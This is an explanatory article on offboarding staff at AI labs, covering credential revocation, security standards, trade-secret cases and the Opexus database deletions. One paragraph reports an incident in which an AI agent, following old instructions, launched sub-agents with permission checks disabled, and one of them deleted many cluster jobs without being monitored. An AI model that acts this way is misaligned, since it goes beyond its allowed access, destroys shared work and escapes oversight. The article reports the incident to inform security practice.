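# Offboarding procedures for departing staff at AI developers

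## What offboarding has to undo at an AI developer

Offboarding is everything an employer does to end a departing person's role, remove their access and recover company property, whether they resigned, were dismissed or laid off, or reached the end of their contract. At most companies this is routine administration. HR opens a ticket, IT closes the person's account, and the person returns their laptop. AI developers, the companies that train large models, follow the same routine with more at stake, because fairly ordinary researchers there handle material every day that rivals and foreign governments would like to have.

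Ines, a hypothetical employee, trains language models at a large lab, and Friday is her last day. She signs in through the lab's identity provider, a central system that gives staff access to many applications with one account. Signing in starts a session, a period of signed-in use that can continue after the account is disabled. Some of her applications also hold access tokens, pieces of data that let an application act for her without asking for her password again. She created three API keys, secret strings that let a program use a service, and pasted one into a script that four colleagues now run. She also knows the password to an account that software uses to move half-trained models between storage systems. This is a service account, which is used by software and belongs to no particular person. All of these are credentials, meaning anything that proves to a computer system who or what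 is asking for access.

A departing researcher has two training runs going under her name on the lab's computing cluster, and an AI agent monitors one of them and restarts it when it crashes. She has a badge, a laptop and a security key, a small physical device that proves her identity at sign-in, in her bag. The laptop is a managed device, which means the lab can configure, lock or erase it remotely. Her personal phone has work notes on it, and her personal cloud storage has a folder of plots and some slides that she sent herself before a conference. She is halfway through a paper with two university co-authors, in a shared document that one of them owns. She also remembers a great deal, including which mixtures of training data worked and which expensive ideas failed.

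All of this sorts into access, objects, copies and knowledge.

Access covers the accounts, sessions, tokens, keys and running jobs. The lab can end all of it because the lab or its suppliers control the underlying systems. Staff can revoke a credential or session so that it stops working. If a secret is shared, they rotate it, replacing the old one with a new one for colleagues who still need it. Any access they miss, which still works after the person should have lost it, is called residual access.

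The physical items to recover are the laptop, the security key and the badge. The lab can collect these and check them off if it kept a list of what it issued.

Copies are harder to remove. The lab can delete files from its own storage and from managed devices, but it depends on Ines to disclose and delete any copies on the phone, in the cloud folder and in the co-author's document. It can ask her to sign a termination certificate, which states that she has returned or destroyed company material, but it can't search every place a copy might be.

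No offboarding procedure can remove what a departing employee knows, but the lab can remind them of their duty of confidence and sue if they break it.

These categories overlap slightly. A laptop is an object that holds copies, and its open sessions may also give access. An API key saved in a personal notes app is a copy that also gives access, and it is the only kind of copy the lab can make useless remotely, by rotating the key.

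### Why a lab is a harder case than another software firm

The most valuable thing at an AI developer is the set of files containing its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them and has the hardware can run the model without having paid to train it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report, and it limits the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments so that a theft on that scale would take longer and be easier to spot. Still, a few terabytes fit on a portable drive, and much of what a rival would want is far smaller than the weights. The settings for a training run or a table of experimental results might take up less space than a photo, and a limit on bulk transfers will not catch files that small.

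Work that Ines starts on the cluster she shares with hundreds of colleagues can continue after she leaves. If IT closes her account carelessly, it may kill a run that the lab wants to keep. If it leaves the run alone, a process may go on acting with her permissions. A security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an incident in which such processes went unnoticed. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the sub-agents, and the company found out from the damage. The employee in this incident was not leaving, but a departing employee could start the same kind of process just before her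 last day, and a list of her accounts would not show it.

Researchers work faster when they can read each other's code and results, so labs have a reason to give many people access to much of their code. Someone in Ines's position may have been able to read and copy projects she never worked on. Whoever offboards her therefore can't infer what she has seen from her job title.

### What the standards require

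The fullest of the official texts is PS-4, "Personnel Termination", a control in SP 800-53, the security control catalog of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Personnel Security (PS)*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, reproduces the current wording. When a job ends, the organization must disable the person's access to its systems within a set period and revoke their credentials. It must also hold an exit interview covering security topics it chooses, retrieve security-related property, and keep its own access to the information and systems that the person controlled. For example, if only one employee can open the storage that holds a model, closing that employee's account locks the lab out of it.

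Two optional additions go further. In the first, the organization notifies departing staff of their legally binding duties to protect its information and has them sign an acknowledgment. FedRAMP includes this in none of its baselines, the sets of controls that cloud providers have to meet. In the second, which FedRAMP requires only of its most demanding class, software automatically sends notice of a departure or cuts off access. Notification is a weak point because IT can't close an account until someone reports that its owner is leaving, and in a large organization that news can arrive late or not at all. An earlier revision of PS-4 included a duty to notify and a deadline for doing so, but NIST removed both, according to Open Security Architecture, a site that tracks the catalog.

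A separate control, PS-7, covers contractors. It requires outside providers to report, within a period the organization sets, when someone who holds the organization's credentials leaves or transfers. A lab can depend heavily on these reports. According to rud.is, roughly 50,000 people did human-feedback work for Anthropic through vendors, and only the vendors had vetted them.

NIST's *SP 800-171r3* adapts PS-4 for organizations outside the federal government that handle its sensitive but unclassified information. The AI developer xAI says it follows SP 800-171. The requirement keeps the duties to disable access, revoke credentials and retrieve property, but moves the exit interview to the accompanying discussion. There, NIST explains that the interview reminds people of nondisclosure agreements and possible limits on future employment, and that illness or a walkout can make it impossible.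 NIST also calls prompt action essential when someone is dismissed for cause, and suggests that organizations consider disabling accounts before telling the person. When a company says it follows SP 800-171, the revision matters, because the previous one, preserved in CSF Tools' *3.9.2*, required only in general terms that systems stay protected during and after "terminations and transfers".

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard against which auditors certify companies. Its current edition, ISO (2022), has three controls that apply to leavers. People must return all the organization's assets in their possession when their employment or contract ends. The organization must remove access rights in line with its own policy, and it must define, communicate and enforce the security duties that continue after the job ends. The return requirement is broader than the one in NIST's text. NIST's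 examples of property to retrieve are things like hardware tokens, keys, passes and technical manuals, while ISO counts information among an organization's assets, so the plots in Ines's cloud folder plausibly must be returned.

It is looser in another respect. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* shows that the annex containing the three controls changed from a "comprehensive list" in the old edition to a list of "possible" controls in the new one. A company may leave a control out if it records why in a document called the Statement of Applicability, so an outsider who sees only the certificate doesn't know whether the controls on leavers apply.

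None of these texts specifies how quickly access must end. ISO sets no time limit for leavers, and both NIST documents leave a blank for the organization to fill in. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi chose 72 hours from the last day, or as the supervisor or HR directs, according to TAMU-CC's *PS-4 Personnel Termination*. A third-party reference site, myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, lists a FedRAMP value of one hour, but FedRAMP's own page now assigns no value, so the one-hour limit may be left over from older rules. Two organizations can therefore both meet PS-4 even if one closes Ines's accounts within minutes of her leaving and the other keeps them open until Monday. A lab's statement that it follows the standard reveals little about how quickly it ends access unless the lab also publishes its time limit.

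### Who does what

The standards assign these duties to "the organization" and leave it to divide them up. The most practical guidance on how to do that comes from CERT, the insider-threat researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends a checklist that names who does each task, who verifies it and by when, with a space for initials. The completed checklist goes back to HR before the person leaves.

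Their advice draws on a collection of more than 3,000 insider incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. Because it includes only people who were caught, it can't show how often departing staff do harm, but it does show how they do it. In two cases, former employees needed no skill to get back in because nobody had disabled the accounts they used. One was a director of information technology who used his old administrator account to delete some 1,000 files from the web server about a month after he was dismissed. The other was a systems administrator who used an email account six months after resigning to write to 5,600 customers about a security flaw. The company went out of business soon after.

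The table lists the main owners in that checklist and what each would have to do for Ines. The last column applies the checklist to her case and goes beyond the guide.

| Owner | Tasks in Gardner and colleagues' checklist | For Ines |
|---|---|---|
| HR | Tell the staff who need to know; complete the paperwork; reaffirm intellectual property and nondisclosure agreements | Start the clock, since nobody else can act before HR does |
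| Manager | See that a more senior manager or HR holds an exit interview; give final feedback | List her training runs, scripts and co-authors, and name a new owner for each |
| IT security | Close all accounts; change shared and service-account passwords if the leaver had privileged access; collect sign-in tokens; retain email | End sessions, revoke access tokens, rotate the API keys, stop or reassign the agent |
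| Configuration manager | Take back equipment and check it against the inventory | Recover the laptop |
| Physical security | Collect badges and keys; hold a security debriefing | Recover the badge |
| Legal | None listed | Settle the wording of what she signs; decide what evidence to keep |

The empty cell for legal is odd because the same guide lists legal counsel among the groups an insider-risk program needs, and several of the problems it raises are legal. It warns, for example, that a leaver may have a right under European data protection law to have personal data erased, which can conflict with keeping monitoring records. The checklist also reflects its origins in ordinary offices, with a line for the desk phone but none for API keys or jobs on a cluster. A lab that adopted it unchanged would probably miss the parts of Ines's access most specific to a lab. Her manager, who knows what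 she was running, is best placed to fill that gap.

After an employee leaves, the lab still has to search for copies they may have taken. Gardner and colleagues advise reviewing the employee's online activity for at least 30 days before and after the termination, or 90 days if the data exists, with particular attention to email sent to personal accounts or competitors. This works only if the logs go back far enough, which the lab has to arrange long before anyone resigns.

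### What Anthropic's security documents cover

Anthropic says that it has tried to align its security program broadly with ISO 27001, among other frameworks. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls that protect model weights. None of them concerns leavers, but several would help. Only approved, company-managed devices can sign in to systems that contain weights, so a leaver's password would not work on a home computer. Privileged cloud identities have to re-authenticate every hour, which should limit how long a session could last after the leaver's account is closed. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights. The list does not cover who withdraws a leaver's access, how soon they do it, or who checks.

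Anthropic acknowledges a larger gap in these protections, which it designed against criminals, corporate spies and "unsophisticated insiders" but not sophisticated ones. It defines sophisticated insiders by their access, without mentioning skill or intent, as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access. A researcher who trains models would normally meet that definition until her last day. According to rud.is, the August 2026 edition kept the same ten controls and the same exclusion, with caveats on six of the ten redacted. Anthropic added in that edition that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar.

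Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on October 19, 2026, sets a goal of keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development work by January 1, 2027, and using AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, both human and AI. With such records, the review of a departing employee's last 90 days would be much more informative than a search of her email. The roadmap's public version is redacted, partly so that attackers don't learn too much about current protections. The full version goes to the board, the trust that helps oversee the company, and all full-time employees, so anyone who leaves a full-time job there may take some knowledge of the defenses with them.

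## Choosing when access ends

The standards' duties apply when the job ends, so the employer has to decide what access a leaver keeps during the notice period. Suppose Ines resigned two weeks before her last Friday. Her lab could have left all her access in place until that day. It could have let her keep her email and her own projects but removed her access to the model weights and other teams' code. Or it could have removed all her access within an hour of her resignation and paid her to stay at home for the two weeks.

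The date a lab chooses for ending a departing employee's access only affects what she can do after she resigns. It can't stop her from copying files earlier, as xAI alleges its engineer Xuechen Li did a few days before giving notice.

### What each choice costs

Letting Ines keep full access is best for the work, because somebody has to take over her two training runs and the agent that monitors one of them. She can write down how she configured the runs, but her successor will learn more by watching her handle a crash, and may think of the right questions only after trying to handle one alone. The handover takes days, and Ines needs a working login for it.

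It is also the fairest option for the departing employee. She could have copied the lab's code on any day since she joined, and her resignation is weak evidence that she now intends to. OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple to join it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), and Apple's July 2026 lawsuit names two former employees as defendants. Apple can sue only over copying it has found, so more people may well have taken something. Even if 20 had, the other 380 would have taken nothing.

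The same figure is also a reason for caution. If all 400 had worked two weeks' notice with full access, people about to join OpenAI would have spent a combined 15 years inside Apple's systems. Most would have spent that time tidying up documentation, but a single person could copy a product plan in an afternoon.

A lab that reduces Ines's access is betting that she needs only a narrow range of material for the handover and that a rival would want a broader range. IT would remove her access to projects she never worked on, refuse new requests for weights, block uploads from her laptop to personal accounts, and check her logs daily until she leaves. This is probably the best default for a researcher who resigns on good terms, but many labs may find it hard to do. If a single group membership gives access to the whole code repository and the cluster, IT can't remove only part of that access,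 and her last two weeks are a bad time to start redesigning permissions.

Sometimes the handover itself is sensitive. If Ines chose the data mixture for the next model, her successor needs the same notes a competitor would most like to read. She could hand over her work without a login by sitting beside her successor and explaining it while the successor types. This is slow and takes up two people's time, but it leaves her with nothing to copy.

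Removing all access at once is the simplest option to carry out, because nobody has to judge how trustworthy Ines is or work out which permissions she still needs. The lab loses most of the handover, although it can recover some of it by keeping her on the payroll and phoning her with questions. Her colleagues will also notice how the lab treated her.

The bigger problem with ending access on the day someone resigns is that people plan around it. Employees who have seen this happen to teammates know what to expect. An honest employee will gather her personal files beforehand and may accidentally include some work files. She may also delay resigning until she has finished the handover, so the lab learns later that she is leaving. Someone who means to take files will take them before resigning, when nobody has a particular reason to look.

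Some employers remove access immediately only for people who are going to a competitor, which gives them a reason to lie about where they are going. *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Apple alleges an OpenAI executive advised recruits to do this. A lab that treats all departing staff alike gives them no reason to hide where they are going, though they may still want to hide when they plan to leave. If the lab also pays them in full for the notice period, giving notice early costs them less.

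### Di Liu's last two weeks at Apple

Apple's case against a former engineer, Di Liu, depended on a policy of this kind. Liu was a senior product design engineer on Apple's Vision Pro headset, and the disputed files concerned hardware designs, quality control, costs and suppliers, not model weights. The following account is Apple's.

According to Apple's complaint (2025), Snap, which makes augmented-reality glasses, offered Liu a job on October 18, 2024. He gave notice on October 30 and told colleagues he wanted to spend more time with his family and look after his health. Apple let him stay and keep his access for what it calls the standard two-week departure period. On November 12, three days before he left, he allegedly copied more than a dozen folders holding thousands of files from Apple's storage to his personal cloud account. Apple says he picked the folders individually, renamed and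 reorganized some of them, and deleted files from his work laptop to hide what he had done.

Apple gives departing staff a checklist on returning or destroying confidential documents, and says that Liu visited the web page with these instructions several times in his last days. If that is right, he knew what he was supposed to do, and a clearer reminder would have made no difference.

Apple says it "would not have allowed Mr. Liu continued access had he told the truth." Its lawyers meant this as evidence of his deceit, but it also shows that the control was weak. Apple judged risk by what departing staff told it, and those it most needed to identify had the most reason to lie. An engineer who said he was tired kept his access for two more weeks, when admitting he was going to Snap would have ended it that day.

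According to Apple's dates, cutting off everyone's access at notice would have closed Liu's account 13 days before the alleged copying. Reducing his access might also have been enough, since he moved the files through a personal cloud folder connected to his work laptop, and Apple could have disconnected that folder when he resigned. Neither step would have covered the 12 days between the job offer and his notice, when he had the same motive and Apple didn't know he was leaving. If Apple had routinely cut off access at notice, he could have copied the files during those 12 days.

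Promptly reviewing Liu's laptop would also have helped. The logs recorded the copying, and Gardner and colleagues recommend reviewing the 30 days before and after a departure, which would have covered both November 12 and the day of the offer. Apple did review the laptop at some point, but it didn't sue until June 24, 2025, seven months after Liu left. It brought a single claim against him, for breach of his confidentiality agreement, and did not sue Snap or anyone else.

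The case ended without a trial. In October 2025 Apple accepted Liu's proposal to move the claim into arbitration, a private process already under way between them. The final terms are in the Superior Court of California's *[Proposed] Stipulation Regarding Dismissal* (2026), which the judge signed on March 25, 2026. Liu acknowledged that his agreement obliges him to keep Apple's information confidential. He agreed to return the confidential information he had and to pay Apple damages, but the document doesn't give the amount. The court then dismissed the case with prejudice, so Apple can't bring the same claims again.

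So no court found that Liu lied about his reasons or copied files on November 12. But the settlement makes it hard to doubt Apple's claim that he still had confidential material after he left. About 16 months after his last day, he agreed to return it, and Apple had to go to court and arbitration to get that agreement.

### The employee who went back to Apple

In October 2026 OpenAI made a similar accusation about a man who had left Apple for OpenAI and returned to Apple after six months. OpenAI alleges that he used a personal account to send himself over 100 files on an unreleased OpenAI device and later briefed senior Apple leaders on it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device* (2026). These were also hardware files, and they included images of the device, manufacturing data, supplier information and reports on how to coat and seal components,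 according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026).

His last day was June 2, 2026, and OpenAI says he sent some of the files just after midnight that day, Singapore time. In San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, it was still the morning of June 1. A company that employs people on several continents has to decide which time zone its deadline uses. If it closes accounts at 5 p.m. San Francisco time on the last day, an employee in Singapore keeps access until 8 a.m. the next day.

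OpenAI says it discovered all this through a forensic investigation "arising from this lawsuit", which Apple filed in July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told Apple on October 9, a little over four months after the man's last day. The investigation can't have begun before July, so OpenAI found the files at least a month late, and it might never have found them if Apple hadn't sued. An ordinary exit review looks for this kind of transfer, so OpenAI either didn't do one in June or did one and missed it.

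Apple denies the accusation. It says it began looking on the afternoon OpenAI contacted it and by October 12 had been "unable to locate any OpenAI confidential information". It asked for details so that it could search again, and says OpenAI went to court instead of answering. Apple's lawyers also said the personal phone numbers OpenAI supplied did not match the number the employee used for work at Apple, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). These replies mostly concern whether the files reached Apple's systems. The employee could have sent the files to himself and never uploaded them to Apple, so both companies' accounts of the files could be true, but their accounts of what Apple did with the information conflict.

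On November 27 OpenAI made the allegation in a formal counterclaim, which Shultz quotes. OpenAI alleges that the man took "dozens" of documents back to Apple and sent numerous files to his personal account "in the days before leaving the company". It now suspects that he joined OpenAI in order to take them. Apple called the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own lawsuit, The Straits Times reports, and the court has yet to rule on them.

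If OpenAI is right that he joined the company to take its files, he would have had months to do it, and the choice of access during notice would have mattered much less than it did for Liu. But OpenAI says the transfers happened in his last days, so a lab that cuts or narrows access when an employee gives notice would have had a fair chance of stopping them.

### Dismissals

Most arguments for leaving someone's access in place don't apply when the employer ends the job. A person who has just lost their job is unlikely to do a careful handover and may be angry. Quick removal also can't tempt them to hide plans to leave, because the decision wasn't theirs. The employer chooses the date and hour, so it can prepare in advance. Access should therefore end before or during the meeting where the person is told.

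US employers often cut off access before telling employees that they have lost their jobs. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) points out that some people find out when they can't log in, and concedes that this is neither generous nor humane. In most cases, it's also avoidable. IT can close the accounts in the first minute of the meeting, so that the person hears the news from the manager and has no time to act on it. A remote meeting needs more care, because if the call runs on the employee's work account, closing that account will end the call. The manager can avoid this by calling a personal phone.

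On February 18, 2025, Opexus, a Washington contractor that supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies, fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in one online meeting. It had just discovered Sohaib's criminal record. It cut off Sohaib's access at about the time it fired him but left Muneeb's open. The times below are approximate and come from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), which refers to the firm as Company-1.

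| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus dismisses both brothers, deactivates Sohaib's remote connection and disables his Windows account |
| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to get in and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells him he is still connected |
| 4:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of a government agency's database, then deletes it |
| 4:58 | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database that was in live use |
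| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
| 5:52 | By now he has deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22–6:28 | He copies some 1,805 files belonging to another agency from his work laptop to a USB drive |

Opexus had about six minutes between the dismissal and the first deletion. After that, Muneeb deleted a database about every 35 seconds for almost an hour. Many held records of freedom of information requests and sensitive investigative files.

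The brothers' case allows an unusually clear comparison because they lost the same job in the same meeting and, prosecutors say, had the same aim. Sohaib found his account closed, and his attempt failed. The same timing would have worked for Muneeb if somebody had checked, before the call began, that IT was ready to close the accounts of everyone on it. Opexus also had more warning than most employers, since both men had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access computers without authorization.

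Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, which lists a sentencing hearing for December 16. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegally possessing a firearm. Cutting off access when the brothers' jobs ended could not have prevented the password trafficking. According to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, Sohaib looked up a member of the public's password in a database and gave it to his brother on February 1, more than two weeks before their jobs ended.

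The lesson from Opexus also applies to AI labs, although Opexus was not training a model. Someone with Ines's permissions could stop other people's training runs or delete the saved states of a half-trained model, and either could take less time than deleting 96 databases.

### Garden leave

Garden leave is paid time after notice during which a person remains employed but does no work and has little or no access. It combines immediate removal of access with a long notice period. The leaver can't copy anything new, and can't start at a competitor until the leave ends, by which time some of what they know is out of date.

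Google DeepMind is the best-known example in AI. Al-Sibai, citing Business Insider, writes in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around* that some of DeepMind's UK staff spend six months on garden leave after they quit, and a smaller number spend up to a year. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that the year-long terms apply to some senior researchers. DeepMind also binds some staff, especially those on important projects such as its Gemini models, with noncompete clauses, which bar them from working for a rival after the job ends. Google defends its terms as standard. Critics told reporters that the terms stifle talent and may push researchers to leave the country.

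A researcher who spends a year away from this field keeps their salary but falls behind on methods, and the new employer has to hold a job open for someone who will need to catch up. This hurts the researcher and helps the old employer, which is why the law in both places limits such terms.

English courts enforce a restraint of this kind only as far as the employer reasonably needs it to protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets. An employer also usually needs a clause in the contract to keep someone away from work. In *William Hill v Tucker* (1998), the Court of Appeal refused to hold a spread-betting dealer to garden leave without such a clause, partly because he needed to work to keep his skills sharp. An AI researcher could make the same argument, and also argue that a full year is longer than the secrets stay valuable.

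California is far stricter with employers. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids nearly all noncompete clauses, and most employees there can quit without notice. A lab in San Francisco can offer to pay Ines for six months at home, but it will struggle to stop her if she would rather start her new job on Monday. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is legal in California, but that it would be a problem for OpenAI if those hires brought confidential documents and OpenAI used them. Employers there can do little to stop staff from leaving, so they have to protect their files.

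Garden leave also has a less discussed benefit: it gives the employer time to investigate, provided someone uses that time to look through the logs. OpenAI raised its suspicions with Apple four months after its employee's last day, when he was already back at Apple. Had he been on six months' garden leave, he would still have been an OpenAI employee at that point, with a salary to lose and a duty to cooperate.

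Little evidence suggests that long notice periods keep people from eventually joining rivals. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months before August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to data from the firm Zeki reported by Fortune (2026). These figures cover departures in general, and many of those who left may never have had a garden leave clause. For those who did, the clause probably did more to delay their next job than to change which company they joined.

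## Revoking accounts, keys and sessions on the same day

Suppose Ines's lab decides to end her access at 10 a.m. on her last Friday. IT can disable her main account in seconds, but this doesn't end all her access immediately, though everyone involved may reasonably assume it does. Some access ends within minutes and some lasts for hours. The rest lasts until someone finds and closes it, because the identity provider never controlled it.

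### The HR record and the main account

The checklist in *Offboarding*, a page in the public handbook of the small software company Shorebird, includes setting the leaver's final day in the HR system. This automatically closes their Google Workspace account and ends their access to Google Cloud, because staff sign in to both with the same account. GitHub, where the company keeps its code, "requires manual work". Someone has to remove the leaver from the company's organization there and from the files that list who reviews which code, and also has to remove them from the chat server by hand.

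Revoking access automatically from HR records saves time, but it copies any mistake in those records. If someone enters a departure date as Monday instead of Friday, the departing employee keeps access to every connected system over the weekend. Automation can also miss contractors who work for a vendor, because they may not be in the HR system at all.

The next step is to revoke access at the identity provider. For Entra ID, a widely used product, Microsoft tells administrators to disable the account, revoke its refresh tokens, and disable the person's registered devices. Refresh tokens let applications get new access tokens without another sign-in. Revoking them is a separate action from disabling the account. In the admin center, an administrator clears a box labeled "Account enabled", saves the change, and then selects "Revoke sessions" on the user's overview page. Microsoft added the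 admin center instructions in June 2026, according to *Users Revoke Access* (2026) by Entra Diff, which tracks changes to the company's documentation. Before that, the page covered only typed commands.

A lab that also runs an older directory on its own servers has to disable the departing employee's account there too. Microsoft recommends resetting the password twice in that directory, because an attacker can sometimes sign in with a stored, scrambled form of an old password.

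### Why disabling the account leaves sessions open

When Ines opened a work application on her laptop at 9:50, Entra issued it an access token, which lasts an hour by default, and a refresh token for getting new ones. The application can use the access token without going back to Entra, so disabling Ines's account at 10:00 doesn't end its access until that token expires at 10:50. The application then has to present the refresh token, and Entra refuses to issue a new access token because the account is disabled.

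Most browser-based applications issue their own session token after Ines signs in through Entra, and Entra can't directly revoke it. How soon she loses access depends on how often the application sends her back to Entra, and Microsoft warns that an application might never do this while its own session lasts. Some applications receive updates about disabled accounts, typically every 20 to 40 minutes, and can end her session if the lab has configured them to.

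Microsoft has narrowed the gap for Exchange, SharePoint and Teams with a feature called continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account, Entra notifies these applications, which then refuse that person's tokens even if they haven't expired. Microsoft says this can take up to 15 minutes. Because the main safeguard is now the notification rather than expiry, tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours instead of one. Microsoft maintains that this doesn't weaken security, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) expresses some doubt about the longer lifetimes. The new arrangement is better for offboarding as long as the notification arrives, but if an application misses it, a departing employee could keep access for more than a day instead of an hour.

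Coverage is also uneven. The browser versions of Word and Excel don't fully support the feature, guest accounts are outside it, and someone editing a document with colleagues may keep access until she closes it. Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing code, was due to have it for all customers only by mid-December 2025, according to Wong (2025), a product manager there. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that nobody can revoke these access tokens and that they last until they expire. This is consistent with Microsoft's account, because the covered applications can refuse a token before it expires. Where the feature doesn't apply, IT should plan for access to last the full hour.

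If a lab narrows a departing employee's access during the notice period by removing them from a group, the change can take up to a day to reach Exchange and SharePoint, unless an administrator also revokes the employee's sessions.

### Sessions in the cloud

On AWS, Amazon's cloud, the order of the steps matters. A researcher typically signs in at a portal and takes on a role, a set of permissions that comes with temporary credentials. According to AWS, those credentials last one hour by default, and the customer can extend that to 12 hours.

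Disabling Ines doesn't stop her from taking on more roles. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* warns that a disabled user with an open portal session can keep doing so until an administrator removes her assignments. AWS recommends this order instead:

1. Add her user ID to a policy that denies all actions, which blocks her at once in every role the policy covers.
2. Remove her from every group and assignment that gives her a role.
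3. Disable her at the identity provider, so that she can't open a new portal session.
4. Delete the portal session she has open.
5. Disable her in AWS's own sign-in service.
6. Leave the deny policy in place for at least 12 hours, until any remaining credentials have expired.

If an administrator disables a departing employee's AWS user account before ending the employee's portal session, they can no longer end that session from the console. They have to re-enable the account, end the session, and disable the account again.

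The lab also has to write the deny policy before it needs one. AWS has another control that revokes all of a role's current sessions, but AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* says administrators can't apply it to the roles that staff take on through the portal. It works only on roles the lab set up in other ways, and it affects everyone who uses the role. If Ines shared such a role with 40 other researchers, revoking its sessions would interrupt all of them.

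Jobs that a departing employee started from the command line can also keep running after her account is revoked. According to AWS, its command-line tool renews credentials in the background, so such a job continues until her portal session expires.

### Applications outside single sign-on

Some of the services Ines uses let people sign in without the identity provider, or issue keys that work without it. Valence Security's *Offboarding Under Pressure* (2026) lists GitHub among the common places where departing staff keep access through a local account. Valence sells tools for finding such accounts, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but GitHub's documentation supports the point.

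If a company owns its employees' GitHub accounts, IT suspends a departing employee's account by removing the employee from the GitHub application in the identity provider. If employees use personal accounts, they keep those accounts when they leave, so the company has to remove the departing employee from its enterprise account. According to GitHub's *How should I offboard users?*, the employee's personal tokens and login keys then no longer give access to the company's code. They still exist and would work again if someone added the employee back.

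Some companies have instead only removed the leaver from each of their organizations, which are groups of repositories and members. GitHub warns that this often isn't enough. Ines could remain in the enterprise as an "unaffiliated user", who would lose access to internal code but keep any enterprise-wide role she held and possibly a license for GitHub's AI coding assistant. According to GitHub's *Removing a member from your organization*, she might also keep access to a fork (a linked copy of a repository) if it belongs to an outside organization, such as a university group that works with the lab.

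GitHub's emergency controls previously revoked all of a user's credentials at once. In August, GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced that administrators can now revoke a single type of credential for a single user. They should normally revoke every type on a person's last day, but can delay revoking one type if the lab needs a job that uses one of the person's keys to run until the afternoon.

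Hugging Face, where developers store and share models, lets an organization require approval for its members' tokens. Hugging Face says an administrator can then deny Ines's token, although another administrator can approve it again later. It also says that anyone who has the text of a token can invalidate it, even without rights over the account that owns it, so if the lab finds Ines's personal token in an old script, it can invalidate the token without her help.

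Disabling someone in Entra may not deactivate their account on Weights & Biases, a service that records the settings and results of training runs. Entra can send the instruction as the text "False" instead of the logical value false, and the deactivation can then fail. A setting fixes this, but Weights & Biases warns that the Entra button an administrator would naturally use to test the fix may not work while the setting is on. A successful deactivation removes the user from the organization on the shared cloud service, but on a dedicated or self-managed installation the user's record stays, according to Weights & Biases.

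### Keys that outlast their creator

The table shows how long the main credentials Ines might hold last. It is based on the suppliers' documentation, including reference pages from GitHub and Google Cloud. In the table, a GitHub App is a program she has authorized to act for her on GitHub.

| Credential | How long it lasts | How the lab can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Entra access token | 1 hour by default; up to 28 hours in covered applications | Disable the account; only covered applications respond before expiry |
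| AWS role credentials | 1 hour by default; up to 12 hours | Apply a deny policy that names her |
| Google Cloud service account token | Up to 1 hour by default; up to 12 hours if extended | Disable the service account or deny it access |
| GitHub App user token | 8 hours by default | Remove her from the enterprise |
| GitHub App refresh token | 6 months | Remove her from the enterprise |
| GitHub fine-grained personal token | Up to 1 year, or no expiry | Revoke it or remove her |
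| GitHub classic personal token or SSH key | No set end, but GitHub deletes it after a year without use | Remove her from the enterprise |
| GitHub deploy key | No expiry | Delete it from the repository |
| Hugging Face token | Until someone deletes or invalidates it | Deny or invalidate it |
| Weights & Biases API key | Until someone removes it | Replace it, then remove it |

Deploy keys are the easiest of these to miss. A deploy key lets a server read or change one repository. It belongs to the repository, so it stays active after the company removes the person who created it, according to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*. A key with write access has the same powers as an organization member with admin access. If the departing employee created the key with a personal access token, deleting the token also deletes the key, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys*, and the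 server that relied on the key stops working.

Deepgram, which sells speech recognition through an API, does the opposite and ties every key to its creator's account. *Safely Removing Team Members With Active API Keys* explains that team members lose all API access when they are removed, so an administrator has to move live services to other keys first. The console warns about this before the removal goes through. Deepgram advises customers to create keys for live services from a stable service account.

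For most keys, a lab would do better with Deepgram's design, in which a key stops working when its owner's account is removed. If Ines's key stops working and something breaks, somebody will complain within minutes, but nobody has a reason to look for a key that still works after she leaves.

### Secrets that colleagues still use

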